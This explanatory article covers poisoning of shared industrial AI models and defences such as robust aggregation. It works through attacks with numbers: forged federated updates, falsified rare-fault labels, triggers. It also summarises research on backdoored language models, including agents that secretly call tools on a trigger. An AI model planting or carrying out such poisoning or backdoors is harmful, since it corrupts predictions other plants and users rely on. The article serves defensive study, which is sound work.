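# Poisoning of industrial AI models trained on data from many plants

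## What do plants share when a model is trained across many sites?

Industrial AI models turn readings from machines into predictions, such as how long a bearing will last, whether a circuit board has a fault, or how much power a wind turbine will deliver over the next few hours. Equipment vendors, cloud analytics firms and groups of operators often train one such model on contributions from many plants and then use it at all of them. Here, a *site* is one contributor, usually a plant or an operator but sometimes a single turbine. The *shared model* is the model produced from several sites' contributions.

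*Poisoning* means corrupting a model through the material it learns from. If a plant trains a model alone, poisoning it affects only that plant. But when plants share a model, an intruder who controls one site may be able to change the predictions at all the others, even those whose own networks haven't been breached. Whether this is possible depends on what the sites share and what they receive in return.

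### Too few failures

Plants share mainly because each has too few failures of its own to learn from. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (Landau, de Pater and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem for aircraft engines. Airlines monitor their engines continuously but replace parts before they break, so they collect many readings from working engines and very few histories that run all the way to a failure. A model that estimates an engine's remaining life needs those histories, because people can tell how much life the engine had left at each earlier moment only after it fails.

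A single airline may have too few engine failures to train a model on, but pooling the failures of six airlines might provide enough. Landau and colleagues tested this on N-CMAPSS, a public dataset of simulated engine histories, which they divided among six imaginary airlines. Training together gave more accurate estimates than training alone for five of the six, while the sixth would have done better alone. The typical gain is large enough to explain why vendors and operators want to train together.

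### Pooled training

The simplest way to share is *pooled training*, in which each customer's plant sends its sensor records of vibration, temperature and similar quantities to a vendor's cloud. Analysts or software then label the records, for example by marking one stretch of vibration as coming from a worn bearing and another as coming from a healthy pump. The vendor trains a model on the whole collection and applies it to new readings from every customer. Some vendors install the model at the plant, while others keep it in the cloud and return only the diagnosis. This choice makes little difference to poisoning, since the same model produces the diagnosis either way.

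Augury, a company that monitors factory machinery, has a generic model "crowdsourced from all of Augury's customers" and can also build customised ones, according to its marketing director, James Newman, in Augury's *Big News at Scale*. Artem Kroupenev, the head of strategy, said in an interview, ManufacturingTomorrow's *The Library of Machine Malfunctions and Changing the Factory-Worker Relationship*, that the underlying library held over 600 million machine hours, that Augury had trained several neural networks on it, and that the company covered more than a thousand factories. The company's product page, Augury's *Machine Failures Are Predictable. Treat Them That Way*, now lists 1.1 billion hours and more than 300,000 machines.

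Besides readings, Augury's customers contribute repair reports, feedback and comments, which the company uses a large language model to turn into training labels. This allowed it to divide one broad fault type, structural looseness, into machines that aren't bolted down properly and machines with a broken bearing inside. More precise labels are useful, but what a technician types at one plant may become a label for a model that serves a thousand others. Augury's own vibration analysts also now have less checking to do, which Newman counts as a benefit.

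Other vendors' accounts are less clear. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, its customer Tractian monitors 200,000 machines for 1,500 manufacturers and has trained its models on 3.5 billion sensor samples to detect failures, find causes and prescribe repairs. This suggests that customers share a common model, but NVIDIA does not identify whose machines supplied the samples, so its account does not show that one customer's data affect another customer's diagnosis.

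A vendor can serve many customers and still train a separate model for each machine. SmartSignal, a monitoring product from the power-equipment maker GE Vernova, bases its recommendations for each piece of equipment on "its own historical data", according to GE Vernova's brochure *SmartSignal* (2024). GE Vernova's *Maximizing Availability for the Largest Fleet* describes how the company's own gas turbine business uses the product to protect its customers' fleets. Each turbine, pump or compressor gets an anomaly model that compares its readings with its own normal behaviour, so false data from one owner would not affect another owner's anomaly model. Customers do share reference knowledge for diagnosis. GE Vernova's product page, *Predictive Analytics Software*, describes a step that compares each alert with warning patterns drawn from over 19,500 assets.

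### Federated learning

Many operators do not want to share their data. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and their partners acknowledge in their joint guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, that operators may refuse to let vendors train on operational data because it can contain trade secrets. Landau and colleagues found that airlines were averse to sharing even anonymised data. Manufacturers have further reasons. Siemens, in *General, yet specific* (2026), mentions export controls on production data for goods with military uses, and timestamps that would let an outsider work out how much a listed company is producing. Uploading camera images from a production line also costs money.

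*Federated learning* gets around this by moving the model instead of the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for mobile phones. Training proceeds in rounds, and in an industrial setting a round goes like this:

1. A server sends the current model to the sites. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$ in round $t$.
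2. Each site trains the model on its own records. It takes a small batch of records $b$, calculates how the model's error $\ell$ on that batch depends on each parameter, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It works through all its records in this way, perhaps several times.
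3. Each site sends back its *update*, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received. The records stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates into one change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The formula that the server applies in step 4 is the *aggregation rule*. McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted average, federated averaging or FedAvg:

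$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites taking part, $n_k$ is the number of training records at site $k$, $n$ is the total over those sites, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that site $k$ arrived at. The shares $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the same rule can be written in terms of updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

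Suppose two plants take part, one with 3,000 records and one with 1,000. If the larger plant's training raises a parameter by 0.2 and the smaller plant's lowers it by 0.2, the shared parameter goes up by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. The formula weights each plant's change by its share of the records, whether or not the change is sensible.

The server sends every site the same model at the start of each round, because averaging the parameters of neural networks can work badly when they start from different ones. This also gives every site, honest or not, a complete copy of the shared model to study. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on different examples, and averaging their parameters. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started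 from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone.

### Federated models at work

The Siemens electronics plants at Amberg and Erlangen share a federated model. They make controllers and drives for factory automation, and cameras inspect the circuit boards for misplaced components and bad solder joints. The inspection used to miss errors and flag good boards as faulty. An earlier model corrected the inspection results but worked only for the board types in its training data, so engineers had to adapt it for each new board, line and location. Siemens and the Hamburg start-up Katulu replaced that model with a neural network that both plants train through Katulu's server in a public cloud.

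In *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023), Siemens and Katulu report that the share of real anomalies their model caught rose from 77% to 95%, and that its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, rose from 84% to 98%. Both plants belong to one owner, so the project tests the technique more than trust between firms, though the two companies have been looking for other electronics manufacturers to join. Siemens concedes that a single model for all plants involves compromises, because what suits Erlangen may not suit Amberg. Its researchers in Austria have patented a variant in which the plants share some parameters and keep others local, which was still in laboratory tests in June 2026.

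Katulu offers the same approach to machine builders, who want to learn from their customers' machines but often cannot see the data. According to Hannover Messe's *How machines learn from each other without learning about each other*, the builder creates the initial model from data recorded in its own laboratory, and the customers' models are encrypted in transit. In principle, a machine-tool maker could learn this way even from tools in defence factories.

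However, the word "federated" on a product page does not show what the machines share. ei3's *Federated Learning with ConnectedAI* describes software that learns on each machine separately and, where the operator permits, shares "event-based data" across the fleet. The machines may share a model or only a list of events, so the description does not establish that one machine's data retrain another machine's model.

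Research projects have gone further than the products. In *A Behaviour-Aware Federated Forecasting Framework for Distributed Stand-Alone Wind Turbines*, Li, Liu and Astefanoaei (2026) used real records from 400 small Danish turbines on farms, at homes and at small businesses. They treated each turbine as a site, sorted the turbines into seven groups by long-term behaviour, and used FedAvg to train forecasting models separately for each group. Each model uses the past 24 hours of data to predict the next three hours. Turbines share a model only within their group, so a corrupted turbine would contribute to its own group's forecasts but not to those of other groups.

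### A few plants or a billion phones

Much of the research on federated learning, including attacks on it, is about federations of phones, which are quite different from industrial ones. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call a federation of organisations "cross-silo" and one of phones or other small devices "cross-device". A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 members, almost all of them available all the time. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also give the usual number as no more than a hundred. A cross-device federation draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part once.

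These numbers affect both how much influence a compromised participant has and how easily the operator can monitor it. Even if the server picks 5,000 phones per round from a population of only a million, a compromised phone has a one in 200 chance of being in any given round, and is then one of 5,000 participants. A compromised plant in a federation of ten is normally in every round, with about a tenth of the weight if the plants hold similar amounts of data. It can send a poisoned update, examine the model that comes back, and send another. However, the operator of an industrial server knows every member by name and can compare what a plant sends today with what it sent last week, which is hardly possible with phones that take part only once. Results from experiments with phone-sized federations may therefore overstate or understate the risk to plants.

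### From the model to the machine

The harm a bad shared model can do depends on who or what acts on its output. CISA and ASD's ACSC sort the uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. At the plant level, models predict maintenance needs and generate recommendations for operators. Closer to the machinery, they monitor the control system's data for early signs of trouble and raise alerts. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state.

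When a model gives maintenance advice, a person decides whether to act on it. If the model classifies a worn bearing as healthy, the bearing runs until it breaks, and if it classifies a healthy bearing as worn, the result is an unnecessary shutdown and a wasted spare part. A technician may notice either mistake, although CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. A faulty inspection model lets defective products leave the factory. At Amberg and Erlangen, those products would be controllers and drives for other factories. Wind forecasts help determine which power stations run, so forecasts that err in the same direction across a whole fleet would leave grid operators with too much power or too little.

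*Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems* (Quan, Pathirana and colleagues, 2025) surveys attack detection as one of the main applications of federated learning to physical systems. Attackers have an obvious interest in silencing intrusion alarms, but a shared alarm model can also miss anomalies when nobody has attacked it. *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* (Villegas-Ch, 2026) reports on anomaly detectors trained on records from industrial and medical devices. The model trained on pooled data caught 99.3% of the anomalies, while the federated model, trained with FedAvg, caught 53% overall and only 29% on the medical devices. The federated model still scored 0.995 out of 1 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks anomalies above normal behaviour, which suggests that its scores no longer fitted the alarm threshold. A plant that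 checked only the ranking score would not have noticed the missed anomalies.

A model affects a process most directly by changing *setpoints*, the target values for temperature, pressure or speed that a controller tries to hold. If it does this itself, its error becomes a physical change before anyone can check it. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. The deployments described above produce diagnoses, inspection verdicts and forecasts rather than controlling the process directly.

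### Ways to poison a shared model

Corruption is not always deliberate. McMahan and colleagues listed phones that send corrupted updates as a practical problem for a real system, but left it outside the scope of their work. Landau and colleagues point out that faulty sensors are enough to cause harm. FedAvg weights an airline by how many records it has, whatever their quality, so noisy records count as much as accurate ones.

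*Data poisoning* means corrupting the training data without altering the training software. An intruder with access to a plant's stored readings or repair reports might, for example, relabel recordings of worn bearings as healthy. This works against both pooled training and federated learning. A vendor that pools data holds the false records and can in principle find them, but in federated learning the records stay at the site and the server receives only a model update computed from them. Siemens and Katulu acknowledge that some poisoned datasets escape detection if each site's data and model are examined in isolation.

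*Update poisoning*, often called model poisoning in the research literature, means corrupting the update itself. It applies only to federated learning, and the intruder must control the software that trains the model at the site, which is harder than getting access to a database. But the intruder doesn't have to find data that would produce the desired change. Unless the server checks the update, it will accept any list of numbers of the right length, however large the numbers are.

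An attacker can use either method to make the model worse in general, which the sites may notice fairly soon. A *backdoor* is harder to notice. It is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the *trigger*. A backdoored vibration model might diagnose worn bearings correctly on every ordinary recording but report "healthy" whenever a certain faint pulse is present. Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's answer. A normal accuracy test gives almost no information about that rate, because the test data do not contain the trigger.

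A *Byzantine* site is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The standard defence in federated learning, Byzantine-robust aggregation, replaces FedAvg's plain average with a rule meant to give a usable model even when some sites are Byzantine.

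## How far can one site move the shared model?

FedAvg multiplies each site's update by that site's share of the records and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker controls one site, with share $p$, and can send any update at all. Write $H$ for the honest sites' part of the sum and $\Delta_a$ for the attacker's update. The server then changes the shared model by

$$H + p\,\Delta_a .$$

If the attacker wants this change to equal some vector $U$, the update to send is

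$$\Delta_a = \frac{U - H}{p} .$$

A solution exists for every $U$, however small $p$ is, as long as it isn't zero.

Suppose ten plants have equal amounts of data. Training at nine of them raises a certain parameter by 1, but the attacker at the tenth wants the average change to be −1. The ten changes must add up to −10, so the tenth plant sends −19. The same arithmetic works for every parameter, so the attacker can choose the average change in all of them at once.

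*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them, a single Byzantine site can set the result to any value. A Byzantine site is one that can send any update and may know what the other sites sent. Plain averaging is one such rule, so it cannot tolerate even one Byzantine site. The server could give the attacker's site a weight of zero, but only if it already knew which site that was.

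With more sites, the attacker only needs a larger update. Among a hundred equal plants it has to send −199, compared with −19 among ten, and FedAvg does not limit the size of an update. The attacker may also be able to succeed with a smaller update by overstating how many records it has. If the server accepts each site's own count, a plant in the group of ten can claim nine times its actual number. This raises its weight from a tenth to a half, so an update of −3 is enough.

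The formula requires the attacker to know $H$. Blanchard and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees everything, but a real one can estimate $H$. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who takes the last change in the shared model, subtracts its own contribution, and assumes that the other sites will send much the same again. This method suits an industrial federation, where a plant sees the model in every round. The estimate needn't be exact. If the nine honest plants each send 1.1 instead of the expected 1, the average comes out at −0.91 instead of −1.

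Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this attack on a model that recognises handwritten digits, with ten honest participants holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. In their system each participant also keeps a local model, and training penalises its distance from the shared one. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the square of the distance, but failed when it was the distance itself, a penalty that caps the size of any update a participant can plausibly send. A cap would also limit the attacker in the ten-plant example. If the server rejected everything outside the range from −1 to 1, the attacker could pull the average down from 1 to 0.8 in a round, but no further.

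### If the attacker can only falsify records

If an intruder controls only a plant's database, the training software still calculates a genuine update from the records there. The intruder can't multiply that update by twenty, or change the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts control over such settings among a malicious participant's powers. But the software can't verify the records, and the intruder can add as many false ones as the plant's systems will accept.

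How much this restricts the intruder depends on which part of the record is false. In a simple classifier, one record pulls on the parameters in proportion to

$$(\text{predicted probabilities} - \text{label}) \times \text{readings}.$$

The entries in the bracket lie between −1 and 1 for any label, so relabelling a worn bearing as healthy can reverse the pull, but the readings still limit its size. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) used this kind of limit to derive a bound for plain averaging in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. If a fraction $\delta$ of equal-sized sites have false labels, and their pull differs from the honest average by at most $A$, the error that remains after long training is of the order of $\delta^2 A^2$. The error here is the squared slope of the honest sites' loss, which would be zero at their own best model. For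 the same $A$, the bound with one poisoned site in twenty is about a quarter of the bound with one in ten. Peng and colleagues proved that $A$ is finite for the simple classifier, and it also stayed bounded for small neural networks in their experiments with one poisoned participant in ten.

Flipping labels can be a fairly weak attack even when it is done at many sites. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated 94 vehicles that learned to recognise malicious messages. Each vehicle averaged its model with those of nearby vehicles instead of going through a server. Flipping every label at the 25 vehicles whose own models were best cut average accuracy from 80.0% to 73.8%. With 70 vehicles poisoned, average accuracy was 53.1%, about as good as guessing.

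False readings are more dangerous, because they remove the limit on the second factor. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that for some models an attacker who can invent whole records is as powerful as one who can invent updates. In their system, site $n$ has data $D_n$ and a local model $\theta_n$, the shared model is $\rho$, and training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n),$$

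where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly the local model fits the site's data and $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty for distance from the shared model. Pick any target for the shared model. If one site could steer $\rho$ to that target with false updates, there is also a dataset that brings $\rho$ as close to the target as the attacker likes, with honest software at every site. The converse holds as well.

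In their proof, Farhadkhani and colleagues first replace the stream of false updates with one fixed, false local model with the same long-run effect. They then generate records that fit this model. Given enough of them, the honest software learns the false model by itself and sends the updates that the attacker wanted.

Each step holds only under certain conditions. The loss must be convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. The learning rate must be constant, and the false updates must settle towards a limit, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing tactics. A site with enough data must also be able to recover its own preferred local model, whatever the others send. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition if the loss adds up the errors on a site's records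 instead of averaging them, so that adding records increases the site's influence.

Deep neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's condition. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so there is no single set of parameters to recover. The theorem applies to them only if training changes just the last layer, and even then the attacker has to find inputs that produce the right signals at that layer. The theorem therefore suggests that an inspection network like the one at Amberg and Erlangen could be vulnerable, but doesn't prove it.

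The equivalence also does not determine how much false data the attacker needs. In linear regression one record is enough, but its readings must grow in proportion to the number of sites and its label with the square of that number. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a basic outlier check could flag such a record. The attacker can instead use records of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of sites. On the handwritten digits, 2,000 crafted images were effective against 60,000 honest ones.

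The evidence for full neural networks is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) calculated a harmful update at each training step, then searched for images that would make unmodified training software produce a similar update. This reduced an image classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. It was less effective than sending the harmful updates directly, partly because a small colour image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the network has far more parameters. The attacker also had to see the current model and insert new images at every step, which someone who tampers once with a plant's maintenance archive can't do.

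It matters, too, whether the false records all come from one place. Compare a fleet of twenty plants in which one plant's data are entirely false with a fleet in which 5% of every plant's data are false. The number of bad rows is the same. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that the unavoidable error is of the order of

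$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right),$$

where $f$ of the $n$ sites are wholly corrupt, $b$ of the $m$ records at every site are corrupt, $\zeta^2$ measures the differences between honest sites, $\sigma^2$ measures the variation within a site, and $\mu$ describes the shape of the loss. When plants differ a lot from each other, the single corrupt plant does more harm, since its false data could pass for one more unusual plant.

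### Rare faults in pooled data

In pooled training there are no updates to forge, and a plant that supplies 5% of the rows has roughly 5% of the influence on predictions learned from every plant's data, such as what a healthy motor sounds like. For rare faults, its influence can be far from 5%.

Suppose a vendor pools data from 20 plants with 100,000 rows each, 2 million in all. One fault appears in only 500 rows, and 400 of those come from a single plant, perhaps because it runs an older type of compressor. The model estimates a severity score, which should be 100 for this fault, and operators stop the machine when the score reaches 95. An intruder at the plant with the 400 rows changes the score in each of them to 90.

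A flexible model trained to minimise squared error predicts roughly the average of the scores it has seen for similar readings. For this fault the average is now

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 100 = 92,$$

so the model no longer calls for a shutdown at any of the 20 plants. The intruder's plant has 5% of all the rows but 80% of those that teach the fault. In general the prediction moves by $q \times (\text{false value} - \text{true value})$, where $q$ is the plant's share of the rows in that region of the data. With a share of only 5%, the intruder would have to report a score of −60 to get the same result, and a simple range check would catch that.

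The vendor would hardly see the change in the model's overall accuracy. The model is wrong by 8 on 500 rows, which adds $500 \times 8 / 2{,}000{,}000 = 0.002$ to the mean error. Only someone who knows the true scores could see that increase. Measured against the scores in the database, the error is 2 on the 400 false rows and 8 on the 100 honest ones, so the mean rises by only 0.0008.

Training on absolute error instead of squared error, the usual statistical remedy for bad data, makes the model's predictions worse here. It reduces sensitivity to outliers because the model predicts the median instead of the mean. But most of the scores in this region are false, so the true scores are the outliers and the median is 90, the value the intruder reported.

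The example assumes a model flexible enough to treat the fault as a separate case. A less flexible model would blend it with similar conditions, for which other plants supply unpoisoned data. But vendors want precise diagnoses. Each time they divide a broad fault type into narrower ones, as Augury did with structural looseness, each label has fewer rows of data, so one plant can more easily supply most of them.

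Federated learning has the same weakness. In one test, Peng and colleagues gave each of ten participants all the examples of a different class, so no other participant had correct examples of the class that was falsely labeled. Plain averaging then fell short of the accuracy it reached without an attack, and so did every alternative rule they tried.

### Does a larger fleet dilute the attacker?

Vendors like to point to the size of their fleets, and honest data from a large fleet does weaken some attacks by a single plant. If the fleet in the example grows from 20 plants to 200, and the new plants have the fault as often as the other honest ones, the honest rows for it increase from 100 to about 1,050. The intruder's share falls from 80% to 28%, and the prediction recovers to about 97. But if the new plants don't own that type of compressor, they add no rows for the fault and the prediction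 stays at 92. In one industrial test of a federated model, an attack became less successful when the number of sites increased from four to six.

Research on language models suggests that dilution weakens crude poisoning, the kind that makes a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a varying fraction $\epsilon$ of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\epsilon^a$, so a smaller share of bad text did less harm. They proved that $a$ is 2 in smooth textbook problems, where halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. In their language models, $a$ wasn't a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training.

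Backdoors, by contrast, seem to require a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set. The largest test of this up to then was published in October 2025 by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those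 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution, but this can't fully explain the result. If it did, adding clean data would still weaken the attack on industrial models, which may not grow along with the fleet. But Souly and colleagues also trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned a finished model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

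The rare-fault example suggests another reason. Honest documents never contain the trigger, so the attacker supplies every example of what should follow it, and $q$ stays at 100% however much clean text is added. The experiment didn't establish this interpretation, but it would also explain the contrast with general damage, where every clean document counteracts the poison.

Later studies agree only in part:

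| Study | What the attacker wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SilentCall* (2026) | An AI agent that secretly calls a software tool when triggered | The number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share. None of the 161 runs succeeded with fewer than 750, even at 49% of the data |
| *Phantom Transfer* (2026) | A model that keeps bringing up a chosen subject, such as Catholicism | The share mattered, not the number: 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000 |
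| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) | A complex action by an AI agent when triggered | With 2,500 or even 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts |

*SilentCall* comes closest to a replication, but its amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so it is a mild test of dilution. *Phantom Transfer* fits the explanation above, since a habit of mentioning a subject doesn't depend on a rare trigger and ordinary examples may work against it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a single training run for each setting, though the gap between 250 documents and 50,000 is too wide for chance alone to explain. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs evidently depends a great deal on the behaviour being planted. Anthropic limits the 2025 finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

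All of these experiments used language models, and there is no exchange rate between documents and rows of vibration data. The figure of 250 therefore has no direct meaning for a plant. The underlying mechanism could still carry over, and there is some mathematics to suggest when. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single record can plant a backdoor in simple models. For a linear classifier, it's enough that the size $r$ of the record satisfies

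$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training records, $R$ is the largest size of an honest record, $C$ is a training setting, and $\tau$ is a limit on how closely any honest record lines up with the poisoned one. If honest records overlap with the poisoned one, $r$ has to grow with the dataset, and a larger fleet does help. If they don't overlap at all, $\tau$ can shrink to zero, $n$ drops out, and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$ for a fleet of any size.

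Sensor data may well contain such unused directions. Two thermometers on the same bearing normally agree, so the difference between them barely varies in honest records, and a record in which they disagree by 30 degrees would be nearly alone in that direction. Peinemann and colleagues got their attack to work on ordinary tables of measurements as well as on images, usually with much smaller records than the formula requires. However, they didn't study whether anyone would notice the record, and plausibility checks are designed to catch disagreements like the one between the thermometers. Real sensors also drift and fail, so a large fleet may contain some honest records that resemble the trigger and train the model to respond to it correctly. A backdoor in a vibration model also does nothing at another plant until its pattern appears in that plant's own readings, whereas anyone can type a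 trigger phrase into a chatbot.

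## How does Byzantine-robust aggregation work, and what does it guarantee?

A plain average fails against a Byzantine site because doubling an update's size doubles its effect on the average. Byzantine-robust rules limit this effect. Some ignore extreme values of each parameter separately, some compare whole updates with each other, and some limit an update's size or check it against one the server computed itself.

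Suppose seven plants with equal amounts of data train a model with two parameters, and in one round they send these updates:

| Site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (Byzantine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −13.6 |
| Second parameter | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −25.4 |

The average of the six honest updates is (1.1, 1.9). Site 6 is honest but a little unusual, perhaps because its machines are older. The attacker at site 7 has calculated an update that would make the average of all seven (−1, −2). With FedAvg, the shared model would move in almost exactly the opposite direction from the honest average.

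### One parameter at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed two simple rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter:

$$F[j] = \operatorname{median}\big(\Delta_1[j], \ldots, \Delta_n[j]\big),$$

where $\Delta_k[j]$ is the change that site $k$ proposes to parameter $j$, and $F$ is the change the server makes. In order, the values for the first parameter are −13.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, so the median is 1.0. For the second parameter it is 1.9. Site 7 could have sent minus one million with the same result. It still has a little influence, because the median of the first parameter can be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.1, depending on what site 7 sends.

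The *trimmed mean* uses more of the data. The server chooses a number $f$ of Byzantine sites that it wants to tolerate, removes the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter, and averages the rest:

$$F[j] = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{v \in V_j^{\text{trimmed}}} v .$$

With $f = 1$, it removes −13.6 and 1.6 from the first parameter, and the other five values average 1.0. For the second parameter, it removes −25.4 and 2.2, and the rest average 1.84. Each time, it removes one honest value along with the false one. Whatever site 7 sends, the result for the first parameter stays between 1.0 and 1.16.

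Neither rule weights plants by their number of records, as FedAvg does, so a plant gains nothing by overstating how many it has. The drawback is that a plant with ten years of records counts no more than one with a few weeks of them.

### Comparing whole updates

The average is the point with the smallest total of *squared* distances to all the updates. The *geometric median*, which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2022) applied to federated learning in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, leaves out the square:

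$$F = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert \Delta_k - \mu \rVert .$$

Without the square, each update pulls on the result with the same strength, however far away it is. This is also why the attack by Farhadkhani and colleagues in the previous section failed when the penalty was the distance itself. The minimum has no simple formula, so the server has to search for it step by step. In the example, it is at about (1.04, 1.91).

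Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that selects one of the updates sent by the sites. They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one Byzantine site, but two can defeat it together. One sends an enormous update, which pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average, which the rule then selects.

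Their solution, *Krum*, is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. It ignores each update's most distant companions. The server gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, and adopts the update with the lowest score. For seven sites and $f=1$, each update is compared with its four nearest neighbours. Site 1 scores 0.20, site 4 scores 0.30, and sites 2, 3 and 5 score between 0.45 and 0.60. The unusual site 6 scores 2.52, and the attacker scores about 3,825. The server therefore adopts site 1's update, (1.0, 2.0), and ignores everything the other five honest plants have learned in that round.

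*Multi-Krum* discards fewer updates than Krum. In the version by Blanchard and colleagues, the server selects an update with Krum, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has $m$ updates, and averages them. With $m=2$, it selects the updates from sites 1 and 4, which average (1.05, 1.95).

### Limiting size and checking direction

*Norm clipping* shortens any update that exceeds a limit $\tau$ and leaves its direction alone:

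$$\operatorname{Clip}_\tau(\Delta) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)\Delta .$$

The honest updates in the example have lengths between 2.0 and 2.4, while the attacker's is 28.8. Limiting length to 2.5 leaves the honest updates unchanged and shrinks the attacker's to (−1.18, −2.20). The average is then (0.77, 1.31), which points in the right direction but is about 30% too short. The limit is hard to choose because a low one also shortens honest updates, as *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) points out. *SLVR* (2025) sets the limit at a multiple of the median length, which an attacker at one site can barely change.

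In *FLTrust*, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021), the server has a small trusted dataset of its own, the *root set*. In every round it trains on this data to get a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each site then receives a trust score based on the angle between its update and the reference:

$$w_k = \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\}, \qquad F = \frac{\sum_k w_k \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\Delta_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

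An update scores 1 if it points in the same direction as the reference, and 0 if it is at a right angle to it or points backwards. The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so a site can't gain influence by sending a large one. If the reference is (1.2, 1.6), the six honest sites score between 0.96 and 0.99, site 7 scores 0, and the result is (1.00, 1.71).

FLTrust depends on the quality of its root set. A machine builder could use recordings from its own laboratory. But if one plant's machines develop a fault that the laboratory has never recorded, that plant's update may point in a different direction from the one computed on the root set and lose weight, even though it contains information about the new fault.

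| Rule | Change to the shared model | What happens to site 7's update |
|---|---|---|
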